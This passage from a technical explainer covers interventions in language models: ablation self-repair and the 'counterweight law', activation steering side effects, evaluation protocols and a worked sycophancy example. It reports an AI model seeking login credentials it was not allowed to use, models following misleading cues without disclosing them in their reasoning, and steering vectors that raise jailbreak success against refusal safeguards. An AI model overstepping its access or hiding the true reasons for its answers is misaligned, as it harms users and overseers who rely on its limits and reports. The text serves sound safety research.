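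They then searched for heads that now affected the output and called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers. Before the knockout, only four of the eight had closely resembled name movers, and two of the others had copied both names equally. Looking for heads that do the same job in the intact model would therefore have missed some of the backups.

They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. *The Hydra Effect* showed that compensation can occur without dropout, in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without it. The researchers gave the model prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to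 the right answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

The two responses call for different interventions. Suppose that an attention layer adds 3 to the score of the right word. A perfect backup adds 0 while the layer is working and 3 after the developer removes the layer, so the total stays at 3. A perfect eraser subtracts 3 while the layer is working and nothing afterward, so the total stays at 0. Removing the layer has no effect in either case. The developer also has to remove the backup if there is one, but should look for a different component to change if there is an eraser, because the layer never had a net effect on the word's score.

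One way to find backups is to remove the main components first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the three name movers in GPT-2 small and measures how much more each remaining head matters as a result. This measure ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single knockouts, where chance is 50%. The method, which resembles the double knockouts used in genetics, requires the developer to have already found the main heads.

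### Why compensation is partial and uneven

These early studies covered narrow tasks, and *The Hydra Effect* removed whole layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) removed single attention heads while several families of models processed ordinary text. The study compared how much a head directly adds to the next word's score with how much the score falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, other parts of the model have made up the remaining 0.3.

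Models compensated for the removal of many attention heads in later layers, but the compensation was rarely complete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the effect of removing the head, so the model predicted the word better without it. Two identified mechanisms contribute to this compensation.

The first is a side effect of normalization. Before producing its output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, which increases the effect of everything left in it. If a head contributes 2 of the 10 points in a word's score, removing it would leave 8 without rescaling. If the divisor also shrinks by 5%, the score is 8 ÷ 0.95, or about 8.4. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a removed head's direct contribution on average, although they warn that this figure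 is rough. Setting a head's output to zero can change the divisor especially strongly, so they recommend avoiding this or holding the divisor fixed.

In the second mechanism, neurons partly erase what earlier heads write. If a head adds 1 to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often do much of the erasing, but they differ between prompts. For one head in a small model, Rushing and Nanda took the cases with the most compensation and listed the ten neurons that contributed most to each. No neuron appeared on more than 16% of these lists. A developer therefore can't usually remove the compensation by switching off the same few neurons on every prompt.

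They also give a reason why circuit research still works. A few components matter far more than the rest, so one of them will often stand out even after compensation hides much of its measured effect. Compensation was far from complete when Chen and colleagues disabled heads to reduce sycophancy.

### The counterweight law

Rushing and Nanda thought that compensation was unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu proposed one in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026). They argue that the components that seem to compensate for a knockout were already opposing the removed signal in the intact model, and that the knockout merely ends this opposition.

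They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that were responsible for just over half of the model's preference for the right verdict. A knockout compares only two states of the core, present and absent. Ahmad and colleagues instead set it to a series of doses. A dose of +1 is the core's normal value on a statement. A dose of −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between. At each dose, they measured how much a later component supported the right verdict. They found that

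$$\text{contribution} = \text{own} + \text{gain} \times \text{dose}$$

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal about truth, and the gain is how strongly the component responds to the core. A component with a negative gain is a counterweight, and one with a positive gain is a relay.

Take an invented component whose own contribution is 1 and whose gain is −3. Suppose also that the core itself contributes 5 times the dose:

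| Dose | Core | Counterweight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact model) | 5 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −5 | 1 + 3 = 4 | −1 |

The counterweight opposes the right verdict in the intact model and supports it at dose 0. The same formula applies at every dose, but a researcher who compared only those two states might mistake the counterweight for a backup that had switched on. At dose 0, the core has lost 5 points of support, but the total has fallen by only 2. A developer would need a dose below −0.5 to change the model's verdict, whereas any negative dose would be enough without the counterweight.

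Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 followed the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. They chose components whose weights raise or lower the scores of words related to truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold for components in general. They fitted each line to three doses and tested it on two doses in between. The predictions were typically off by about 9% of the component's range.

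This is good evidence against a backup that stays off until the signal falls below some threshold. The evidence that the response is exactly linear is weaker, because a slightly curved fit predicted the in-between doses better. The response levels off at doses below −1, so the law applies only between −1 and +1. The main experiments used only one task, with single-word answers.

In a second test, Ahmad and colleagues returned to GPT-2 small, varied two of its three name movers, and measured ten later heads from the circuit. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all of those were counterweights. By far the largest gain was in a head that earlier researchers had found to suppress whichever word the model is about to predict. Two of the seven backup heads in the test hardly responded. They may respond only when all three name movers are gone, which this experiment didn't test.

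The law could account for some of the unevenness that Rushing and Nanda found, because a knockout amounts to a different dose on each prompt. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for one name mover and found that replacing its output with its average put 40% of prompt pairs outside the range from −1 to +1. The law also fits the erasing neurons, since a neuron that subtracts 0.7 for every 1 that a head adds is a counterweight with a gain of −0.7.

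Rescaling, a different mechanism, explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked in the true-or-false task, far less than Rushing and Nanda's rough figure of 30% would suggest. But the two figures measure different things, and swapping a component's value for a natural one doesn't have to shrink the residual stream, as removing the component often does. Counterweights are probably a common cause of compensation, but two tasks aren't enough to show that they are the only one.

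### Frozen networks and living cells

Compensation in models works more like backups that exist before a deletion, such as duplicate genes in yeast, than like the zebrafish mutants, which raised the activity of related genes. A model's weights don't change while it runs, so after a knockout each later component applies the same function as before to a different input.

This gives developers an advantage over biologists, because developers can look for compensation before they intervene. Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the size of a component's gain from the weights alone, by checking how closely the signals it reads align with what the core writes. The rank correlation between this alignment and the measured gain was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Developers can't tell from the alignment whether a component is a counterweight or a relay, so they still have to run an experiment.

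Further training can change how a model compensates. Ahmad and colleagues compared their models with the versions from before instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. The earlier versions already showed the same kind of opposition, but in Llama, two components that had opposed the verdict only weakly before tuning opposed it outright afterward.

Continuing to train a model with an intervention in place could therefore create new compensation, since training strengthens whatever brings back the responses it rewards. None of these experiments tested that, and it doesn't always happen. For example, retraining did not bring back the gender bias that Marks and colleagues had removed from their classifier.

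### Whether a steering vector escapes the problem

Adding a vector to the residual stream avoids the need to identify every component that writes a signal. If six neurons write the same signal, a developer can subtract it from the stream after the last of them. But later components can write the signal again. The vector also has to act through those components, and some of them may counteract it.

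Cheng and colleagues analyzed how a refusal vector passes through attention heads and found that each head turns the vector into its own output, whose direction doesn't depend on the prompt. If a head's output counteracts the intended effect, it will probably do so on many prompts, and increasing the steering strength will increase the counteraction along with the intended effect.

Ahmad and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Besides changing the core, they trained a perturbation and added it to the output of every attention and MLP layer at the final token, much like a steering vector. Across the four models, 24 components that had been inactive or had pushed the output away from the right verdict began pushing toward it. Perturbing the whole network thus produced the same kind of response as changing one or two neurons.

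Steered models can also recover more visibly. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical tasks while steering them toward unrelated topics. They added a feature's direction at every generated token and adjusted the strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it with a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation. The score rose from 0 to 75, although the second attempt included a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics.

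Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved theirs in less than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses. Vectors built from contrasting Wikipedia text gave a similar rate of 3.6% in the large model, so the effect isn't specific to features from sparse autoencoders. These figures count only explicit restarts, so they exclude any response that drifted back to the topic without one.

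Much of this recovery seems to come from the model processing the text it has already written. McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic openings of steered responses and had the same model continue them without steering. It restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer, so an off-topic opening can trigger a restart without steering. Leaving steering on made restarts less frequent (2% to 3%) and less likely to improve the answer (about 50%).

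That doesn't explain everything that happens after a restart. To test this, they scored how relevant the text was when steering continued from different starting points:

| Text produced under steering | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| No opening supplied | 8.7 |
| After an on-topic opening written without steering | 30.4 |
| After the model's own restart | 54.5 |

Recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the model's own correction being a more useful context than a generic opening, or internal components might also be counteracting the vector. Some evidence supports the second possibility. Zeroing 26 features associated with self-correction reduced the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random features did not.

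Only one of the five models was large, so it is unclear whether larger models generally resist steering more. McKenzie and colleagues cite a study by Ali and colleagues that also found a weaker effect in larger models, using contrastive activation addition on Llama 2. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering toward honesty or other safety-relevant behavior. A vector against sycophancy may be less likely to trigger a restart than one about body positions, because a reply that disagrees with a mistaken user isn't off-topic.

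Instructions can make a model much more likely to resist steering. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, successful recoveries rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. A developer could add such an instruction to protect a model from hostile steering, but it might also weaken a steering vector the developer wants to keep.

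## Measuring and reducing off-target effects in models

When other components counteract an intervention, a developer can strengthen the intervention or remove more components, but either response makes unintended changes more likely. Similar problems occur in biology when drugs act on the wrong protein or gene editing cuts DNA at the wrong site.

### Where side effects come from

One direction in the residual stream can carry several concepts. Behavior-derived vectors are more prone to this problem because they include everything that differed between the two sets of examples. Even well-matched pairs may not solve it, because models probably represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, which would force some directions to overlap. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) hypothesize in *SteeringSafety* that this overlap caused the side effects they measured.

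A component can also contribute to several behaviors. This is a bigger problem for circuit-derived interventions, especially knockouts, which remove everything the component does. A causal test can show that a head affects sycophancy without showing what else it affects. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues warn that steering is more likely to cause side effects when a feature responds to several unrelated things.

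Strong steering can move activations outside their normal range, where later layers may process them poorly. This can happen with both circuit-derived and behavior-derived interventions, but the risk may be greater when a developer steers only a few heads, since each has to change more to produce the same effect. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes one way steering causes damage. In contexts of about 250 tokens, models gave 80% of their attention to fewer than 30 tokens. Steering drew attention away from these tokens, more often at higher strengths.

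The direction of the push matters as well as its size. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, estimate the damage as

$$(x-h)^\top \Sigma\,(x-h)$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $x$ is the steered one, and $\Sigma$ is a matrix that records how large ordinary activations usually are in each direction. Suppose an activation has two unrelated numbers, whose squares average 9 and 1 on ordinary text. Changing the first number by 1 then costs 9, and changing the second by 1 costs only 1.

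In one Qwen model, accuracy on six benchmarks fell as this estimate rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. Steering strength could explain much of this, because stronger steering both raises the estimate and lowers accuracy. The correlations are therefore weaker evidence that the formula identifies the right directions to avoid.

### What to measure

Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, ask whether steering preserves general abilities, whether it preserves related behavior that should stay the same, and whether that related behavior holds on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. They used five steering methods to stop models from refusing harmless requests. The steered models kept their general abilities and mostly still refused harmful requests. But they became much more vulnerable to jailbreaks, even when the researchers had built the steering vectors to preserve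 proper refusals.

Goyal and Daumé III found the same pattern when they steered models to rely on a supplied document over what they had learned in training. The models still answered well without a document, but they became more prone to errors when given irrelevant text. A developer who ran only the first two checks would have approved both interventions.

For an intervention against sycophancy, a reasonable set of measurements might be:

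| What to measure | Examples |
|---|---|
| The target disposition | Agreement with mistaken users, on new prompts |
| Inputs where nothing should change | Users who are right, and questions with no opinion attached |
| Other dispositions | Flattery, refusal, response to the user's feelings |
| General ability | Tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding |
| Fluency | Ratings of coherence and relevance |
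| The same checks under harder conditions | Long conversations, other languages, jailbreak attempts |

Each result needs a comparison with the unsteered model on the same prompts. Random vectors of the same length are also a useful control, because they show how much of a change comes from disturbing the model at all.

### Comparing interventions at equal effect

A steering strength of 1 can have a small effect with one vector and a large effect with another. The units also differ between models. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the scales ranged from 13 to 4,096, so differences in raw strength would mostly have reflected differences in scale. Developers should instead adjust each intervention until it changes the target by the same amount, and then compare the side effects.

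Here are invented results for two vectors that reduce sycophancy, in percentage points:

| Strength | Vector A: drop in sycophancy | Vector A: drop in accuracy | Vector B: drop in sycophancy | Vector B: drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 20 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 30 | 7 |
| 4 | 20 | 8 | 35 | 15 |

Vector A lowers accuracy less than vector B at every strength. But to reduce sycophancy by 20 points, a developer has to use A at a strength of 4, which lowers accuracy by 8 points, or B at a strength of 1, which lowers it by only 3. If a vector can't produce the required effect at any strength, the developer should report that instead of comparing it at a weaker setting.

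Dividing the effect by the side effects is a poor substitute, because interventions that do very little can still score well. Intervention A has a ratio of 5 at a strength of 1, while B has a ratio of about 4.3 at a strength of 2, even though B reduces sycophancy six times as much. Siu and colleagues report such ratios. One method scored above 7 for reducing bias in two models, but no method closed as much as 20% of the gap between the models' original bias scores and a perfect score.

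### What the benchmarks found

Siu and colleagues applied five steering methods to three small models, trying to change refusal, hallucination or bias. They then measured the other behaviors, using 18 datasets in all. Their measure of side effects is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\left(y'_d - y_d\right)^2}$$

where $y_d$ and $y'_d$ are the scores on dataset $d$ before and after steering, and $n$ is the number of datasets outside the target. Squaring removes the sign, so an unintended improvement counts as much as equally large damage.

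By this measure, reasoning changed by less than 2% on average. Social behaviors (including sycophancy) and moral and political judgments changed by more than 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and about 5% in the other two models, so testing only reasoning would have shown almost no side effects. The largest drop in a social behavior was 76%. Steering against hallucination moved political views up to 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another.

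*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared 23 methods of making two Gemma models include a given concept in their answers to ordinary instructions, as in AxBench. No activation method beat a written prompt at this without larger side effects on average. The table gives results for the smaller model, with each method at the strength that gave its best overall score. All ratings run from 0 to 2, and the other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

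| Method | Gain on target, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, English | Loss of fluency, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Learned vector, one layer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Learned vector, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

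In this task, the difference in means had a small effect on the target and large side effects, which more than doubled in other languages. Its effect on the target was the same in those languages, so measuring only the target would not have revealed the problem. Bringing an unrelated concept into an answer inevitably makes it less relevant, so these results may make steering look worse than it would for a disposition such as sycophancy.

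Yang and colleagues also found that weak steering sometimes improved scores it wasn't meant to affect. Reversing the vector removed these gains or turned them into losses, so they came from the vector's direction rather than from a general response to small disturbances.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measures how steering one behavior affects others, across 67 behaviors in three models. Steering one behavior significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. A single pattern explained about 64% of the variation: steering tended to make responses more elaborate or more terse, and to change related traits accordingly.

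The side effects often weren't symmetrical. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two vectors is the same whichever one the developer steers with, so it can't predict both results. Even the best of several similarity measures explained only 23% of the variation in side effects.

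The paper's forecasting method first learns, from ordinary text, how activations at the steered layer relate to activations a few layers later. It then uses probes to estimate which behaviors a given vector will change. For the side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The forecasts are accurate enough to help developers decide which behaviors to test first, but developers still need to run the tests.

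### Vectors that weaken a model's safeguards

Evaluations should check refusal of harmful requests separately, because vectors for unrelated traits can weaken it. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for various traits in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. With simple jailbreak attempts, steering raised this rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. Without jailbreak attempts, the change was usually less than 15 points.

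Li and colleagues attribute these changes to overlap between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction, which they computed as the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones. In one of the jailbreak tests, the overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest model.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* found no such relationship. It used different models and more vectors, and it measured refusal on borderline requests instead of jailbreaks, any of which could explain the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, a developer shouldn't treat a small overlap with the refusal direction as evidence that a vector is safe.

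Removing the refusal direction from a vector would solve the problem if overlap were the whole explanation. Li and Kasneci (2026) tested this in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* and developed an alternative. They search for a direction whose removal from the vector restores refusals without losing the vector's intended effect or increasing refusals of harmless requests. They then subtract that direction from the vector, as a developer would subtract a known topic direction. The table gives mean attack success rates over three traits and seven test conditions.

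| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed | Intended effect kept with learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% | 105% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% | 113% |

Most of the loss of safety could therefore be separated from the vector's intended effect. Removing the standard refusal direction helped only a little in two of the three models, which suggests that overlap with that direction is not the main cause there. The results cover three traits that are unusually easy to steer (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness), so the separation may be less clean for other traits.

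The constraints were essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests. In a test on Llama with one trait, removing both constraints reduced attack success slightly further but raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by about 50 percentage points. With the constraints, the refusal rate on harmless but borderline requests stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered model's. A safety test with only harmful requests would have rated the unconstrained version higher, even though it refuses almost everything.

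The effect on safeguards can also depend on which way the developer steers. Li and colleagues found that steering toward sycophancy generally weakened refusals, but steering away from it may not strengthen them. In Li and Kasneci's tests on Llama, both adding and subtracting vectors for other traits could weaken refusals. A developer who plans to subtract a sycophancy vector should therefore test subtraction directly.

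### Keeping the model accurate when the user is right

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tested whether ready-made persona vectors can reduce sycophancy without making the model contradict users who are right. They took vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge from the library released with *The Assistant Axis* and compared them with a standard vector they built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

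The test asked philosophical questions after the user had stated an opinion. On average, vectors for three critical roles reduced the model's preference for the user's answer, measured as a difference in log probability, by 68% as much as the standard vector in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. In Qwen, the Judge and standard vectors lowered this difference by similar amounts (1.70 and 1.97), but the Judge vector reduced the share of sycophantic answers by only 4.4 percentage points, compared with 20.9 for the standard vector. Random vectors at the same strength as the role vectors also lowered the log-probability difference by an average of 0.76, so part of the effect in Qwen may have little to do with the roles.

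To check accuracy, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones. An AI reviewer graded all 16 responses correct with the Judge, Skeptic and standard vectors, and also without steering. With the third persona vector, Devil's Advocate, it graded 13 correct and couldn't settle the other 3. An earlier keyword search had made the persona vectors look clearly better at preserving accuracy, with 14 correct responses for Judge, 13 for Skeptic and only 9 for the standard vector, but it had misgraded responses. For example, it marked one as hedging when the model plainly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4.

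The study therefore gives no reason to prefer persona vectors for accuracy. It is also weak evidence that any of these vectors is harmless, because an intervention that caused errors on 10% of such claims would still score 16 out of 16 about 19% of the time.

### Whether causal selection reduces side effects

Intervening on only the components that cause a behavior should not change other behaviors. The three large comparisons of side effects don't test this, because they include no methods that use patching or knockout to select components. Results from smaller studies are mixed. Chen and colleagues removed the heads that carry a user's opinion with little loss of accuracy. When Yan and Yao intervened on heads ranked by knockout, the model's code became less likely to work until DuoSteer added a second direction for correctness.

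These mixed results aren't surprising, because the causal tests measured only each component's effect on the target. A developer could also measure each component's effect on the behaviors that should stay the same, and discard any component that strongly affects both those behaviors and the target. This would take more computation but would address side effects directly.

Off-target effects would be easier to reduce if different behaviors depended on separate components, and there is a little evidence that refusal and sycophancy do. An informal analysis of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used gradients to estimate which sparse-autoencoder features affect each behavior. The strongest refusal features were around layer 11 and the strongest sycophancy features around layer 18, and no feature was among the strongest for both.

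The analysis covers only one model and one kind of social pressure, and at most nine features per behavior passed the threshold at any layer it lists. The top sycophancy feature also responded to mathematical notation. The analysis did not test whether suppressing sycophancy changes refusal. Even if the features are separate, a change to refusal features at layer 11 passes through layer 18, where it could affect sycophancy.

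### Ways to reduce side effects

Many small changes to a model may be safer than one large one. In Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' experiments, steering the smallest sets of heads tended to do the most damage, even though it touched fewer components. Similarly, in Yang and colleagues' table, learned vectors applied at all layers had a larger effect on the target than the one-layer version and did much less damage to fluency.

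A developer can also limit how far steering moves the model from its normal behavior. Siu and colleagues normally reject any setting that changes the next-word probabilities on harmless prompts by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this filter, steering was more effective on refusal and hallucination, but its side effects often more than doubled.

Nguyen and colleagues instead keep the activation's length fixed and rotate it toward the target along the path that is least damaging according to their formula. At the same success rate, their method kept up to 20% more accuracy than adding a vector. But a plain rotation that doesn't use the formula did almost as well. Averaged over all strengths, its accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of theirs in all four models. Most of the benefit probably comes from keeping the length fixed, which is simple to do.

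Removing the unwanted part of a vector works best when that part contributes little to the intended effect. In one test, when Li and Kasneci removed two directions instead of one, attack success fell slightly further, but the vector lost more than half of its intended effect. Similarly, in *Don't Lose Focus*, preventing a truthfulness vector from disturbing attention restored performance on other tasks, but stricter protection made the vector less effective at improving truthfulness.

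Conditional steering leaves the vector unchanged and applies it only to some inputs. A common version compares the prompt's activation $p$ with a stored condition vector $c$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v\,[\cos(p, c) > \tau]$$

The developer therefore steers only when the similarity exceeds the threshold $\tau$. For refusal, Siu and colleagues found that this was as effective as steering without the KL filter and had side effects close to those of steering with it. It also worked well for hallucination. It failed for bias because the bias prompts were too similar to the ordinary prompts used to set the threshold, so the condition was met too often.

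Sycophancy may be a hard case for the same reason, since a mistaken user can sound exactly like a correct one. Suppose users are right in 800 of 1,000 conversations, and a detector flags 90% of the mistaken users and 10% of the correct ones. The developer would then steer 180 conversations with mistaken users and 80 with correct ones. That is far better than steering all 800 with correct users, but almost a third of the steered conversations would not need it.

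The condition can also apply to individual components. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* addresses conflicts between a user's instructions and the system prompt. For each prompt, its method finds the attention heads in which the user's instruction contributes more to the next word than the system prompt does, and rebalances only those heads. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, this raised compliance with the system prompt from 6.8% to 83.5%. The method requires identifying which parts of the prompt conflict, which is easier for two instructions than for a user's opinion and the truth.

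## Testing whether an intervention will hold, and choosing a route

Developers can test circuit-derived and behavior-derived interventions in the same way, because both are meant to reduce one behavior and change little else. The procedure uses several of the controls that biologists use for knockouts and drugs.

1. Write down the disposition, the smallest change in it that would be worthwhile, and the largest acceptable side effects.
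2. Split the data by topic into separate parts for building, tuning and testing.
3. Tune every candidate to about the same effect on the target, then stop adjusting it.
4. Test the candidates alongside the unchanged model, a written instruction, random vectors of equal length, randomly chosen components, and vectors or replacement values from unrelated inputs.
5. Include new topics, new formats and long conversations.
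6. Repeat the tests after any change to the model or its standing instructions.

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) shows why it helps to set the criteria for success before testing. In Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, vectors meant to favor one ethical framework over a rival did almost no harm to accuracy or coherence and left refusals unchanged. A developer who checked only side effects would have approved them, but none met the usefulness criterion set in advance. The vectors for two rival frameworks usually moved both scores in the same direction, whereas written instructions favored the intended framework. A similar check for sycophancy would be to build a vector for general disagreement and see whether it has the same effect as the candor vector.

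Tuning should cover several strengths, both positive and negative. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a developer's report on a model's tests) describes a feature for unsafe and risky code. In one transcript, the model was searching for login credentials it shouldn't have used. Subtracting the feature made it pursue the task by ordinary means. Adding a moderate amount also reduced the search, because the model refused more often. In some other settings, adding a moderate amount increased the bad behavior and adding a larger amount reduced it.

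Long conversations need a separate test because steering can become less effective over many turns. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* followed Qwen3-8B through 20-turn conversations and measured the share of replies that were fluent and expressed the intended concept. The share fell from 36% to 10% with contrastive activation addition, as the model began repeating itself, and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt. The researchers had tuned the steering methods on the first reply only, as many developers probably would.

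Yang and colleagues measure how much of an effect survives in a new setting by dividing the average effect in four new languages by the effect in English. They compare each steered result with the unsteered model in the same language, since the model may behave differently across languages even without steering. If steering cuts sycophancy by 20 points in English and by an average of 12 points in the four new languages, 60% of the effect survives.

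Further training is a good reason to test an intervention again. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. A circuit found in an earlier version of a model may therefore no longer be the right place to intervene.

### How many trials rare failures require

Suppose an intervention fails on a share $p$ of inputs. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result still allows at 95% confidence:

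$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials with no failures | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures a day in a service with a million relevant conversations a day.

The trials also have to be independent. If a developer rewords ten questions 30 times each, and the wording never affects the outcome, the 300 trials contain no more information than ten trials would. The true rate could then be as high as 26%.

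The bound applies only to inputs like the ones in the test. Three hundred single replies without a failure are almost no evidence of how the model will behave when a user keeps up the pressure for an hour. Developers should also search for failures, for example by having another model try to provoke them. That is a better way to find failures, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users will encounter them.

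### A worked example: reducing sycophancy

The numbers in this example are invented. A model agrees with mistaken users 40% of the time on questions it otherwise answers correctly. The developer sets the limits in the table below and accepts a result only if its whole 95% confidence interval falls within the limit. Each test has 1,000 prompts, except the long-conversation test, which has 500 conversations, and the knowledge test, which has 5,000 questions.

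The behavior-derived candidate subtracts a difference-in-means vector at one layer. For the circuit-derived candidate, the developer uses activation patching to find 12 heads that carry the user's opinion, then replaces each head's output with its average on questions that don't state an opinion.

| Measure | Limit | No change | Written instruction | Vector at one layer | Opinion heads replaced |
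|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a mistaken user | At most 20% | 40% | 24% | 16% | 17% |
| Same, after five messages of pressure | At most 30% | 60% | 41% | 25% | 46% |
| Agrees with a correct user | At least 92% | 95% | 94% | 87% | 94% |
| Knowledge test | At least 68% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests | At most 4% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Random vectors of the same length leave agreement with mistaken users at 38%, and replacing random heads leaves it at 39%. Simply disturbing the model therefore explains little of either effect.

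Neither candidate passes. The vector makes the model contradict too many users who are right. Replacing the heads avoids that but is much less effective once the user persists, perhaps because other heads respond to repeated pressure. Chen and colleagues found something similar with "Are you sure?" The developer shouldn't relax a limit just because a candidate came close. If the limits had been set for a product that answers only one question at a time, replacing the heads would have been the right choice.

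The developer can still combine the two approaches. Steering with the vector can reduce sycophancy in long conversations. To find which heads carry this effect, the developer patches activations from steered runs into unsteered ones, one head at a time, and identifies 20 that matter. Five of them also strongly affect agreement with correct users, so the developer drops them. The developer then computes a difference-in-means vector at each of the other 15 and tunes the steering strength.

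The developer tests the new version on fresh questions, because the results on the old ones shaped its design. The developer also reruns the earlier candidates on the fresh questions, and their results barely change. The new version scores 15% with mistaken users, 24% after five messages, 94% with correct users, 70% on knowledge and 2% on harmful requests. It meets every limit, so the developer keeps it.

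If the new version had done no better than the original vector, the developer should have discarded it, even if the evidence about the 15 heads was convincing. The work on fact editing and truthfulness showed that a causal site isn't always the best place to intervene.

### Whether vectors for faithful reasoning transfer

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether steering vectors work outside the setting they came from. The researchers added a misleading cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a Stanford professor's support for a wrong answer. They checked whether the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, mentioned the cue. If a model follows the cue without mentioning it, its chain of thought omits part of the reason for its answer.

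Steering reliably increased mentions of the cue in only the largest of the three models, Gemma-3 12B. These are its results with the professor cue on tests of broad knowledge (MMLU), varied reasoning (BBH) and graduate-level science (GPQA):

| Test | Began mentioning the cue | Stopped mentioning it | Net change | Followed the cue without mentioning it, as a share of answers that followed it | Change in accuracy |
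|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29% | 3% | +26 points | 31% → 5% | −7 points |
| BBH | 13% | 3% | +10 points | 33% → 23% | +1 point |
| GPQA | 22% | 16% | +6 points | 39% → 37% | 0 points |

On GPQA, steering changed many responses in each direction, but the net gain was small. Most of that gain came from responses that hadn't followed the cue, so some of them may now mention a cue that didn't influence the answer.

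Where steering worked, the source of the vector mattered little. A vector's effect in a new setting correlated strongly with how well that setting's own vector worked there (0.87 across cues and 0.97 across datasets), but hardly at all with the vector's effect in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22). The high correlations are partly an artifact of measuring both effects on the same questions. With separate questions they fell to 0.41 and 0.75, although smaller samples probably explain much of the drop. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from datasets where steering had no benefit still increased mentions of the cue on GPQA. A developer has to test a vector in each setting where people will use it, because its performance in the original setting poorly predicts its performance elsewhere.

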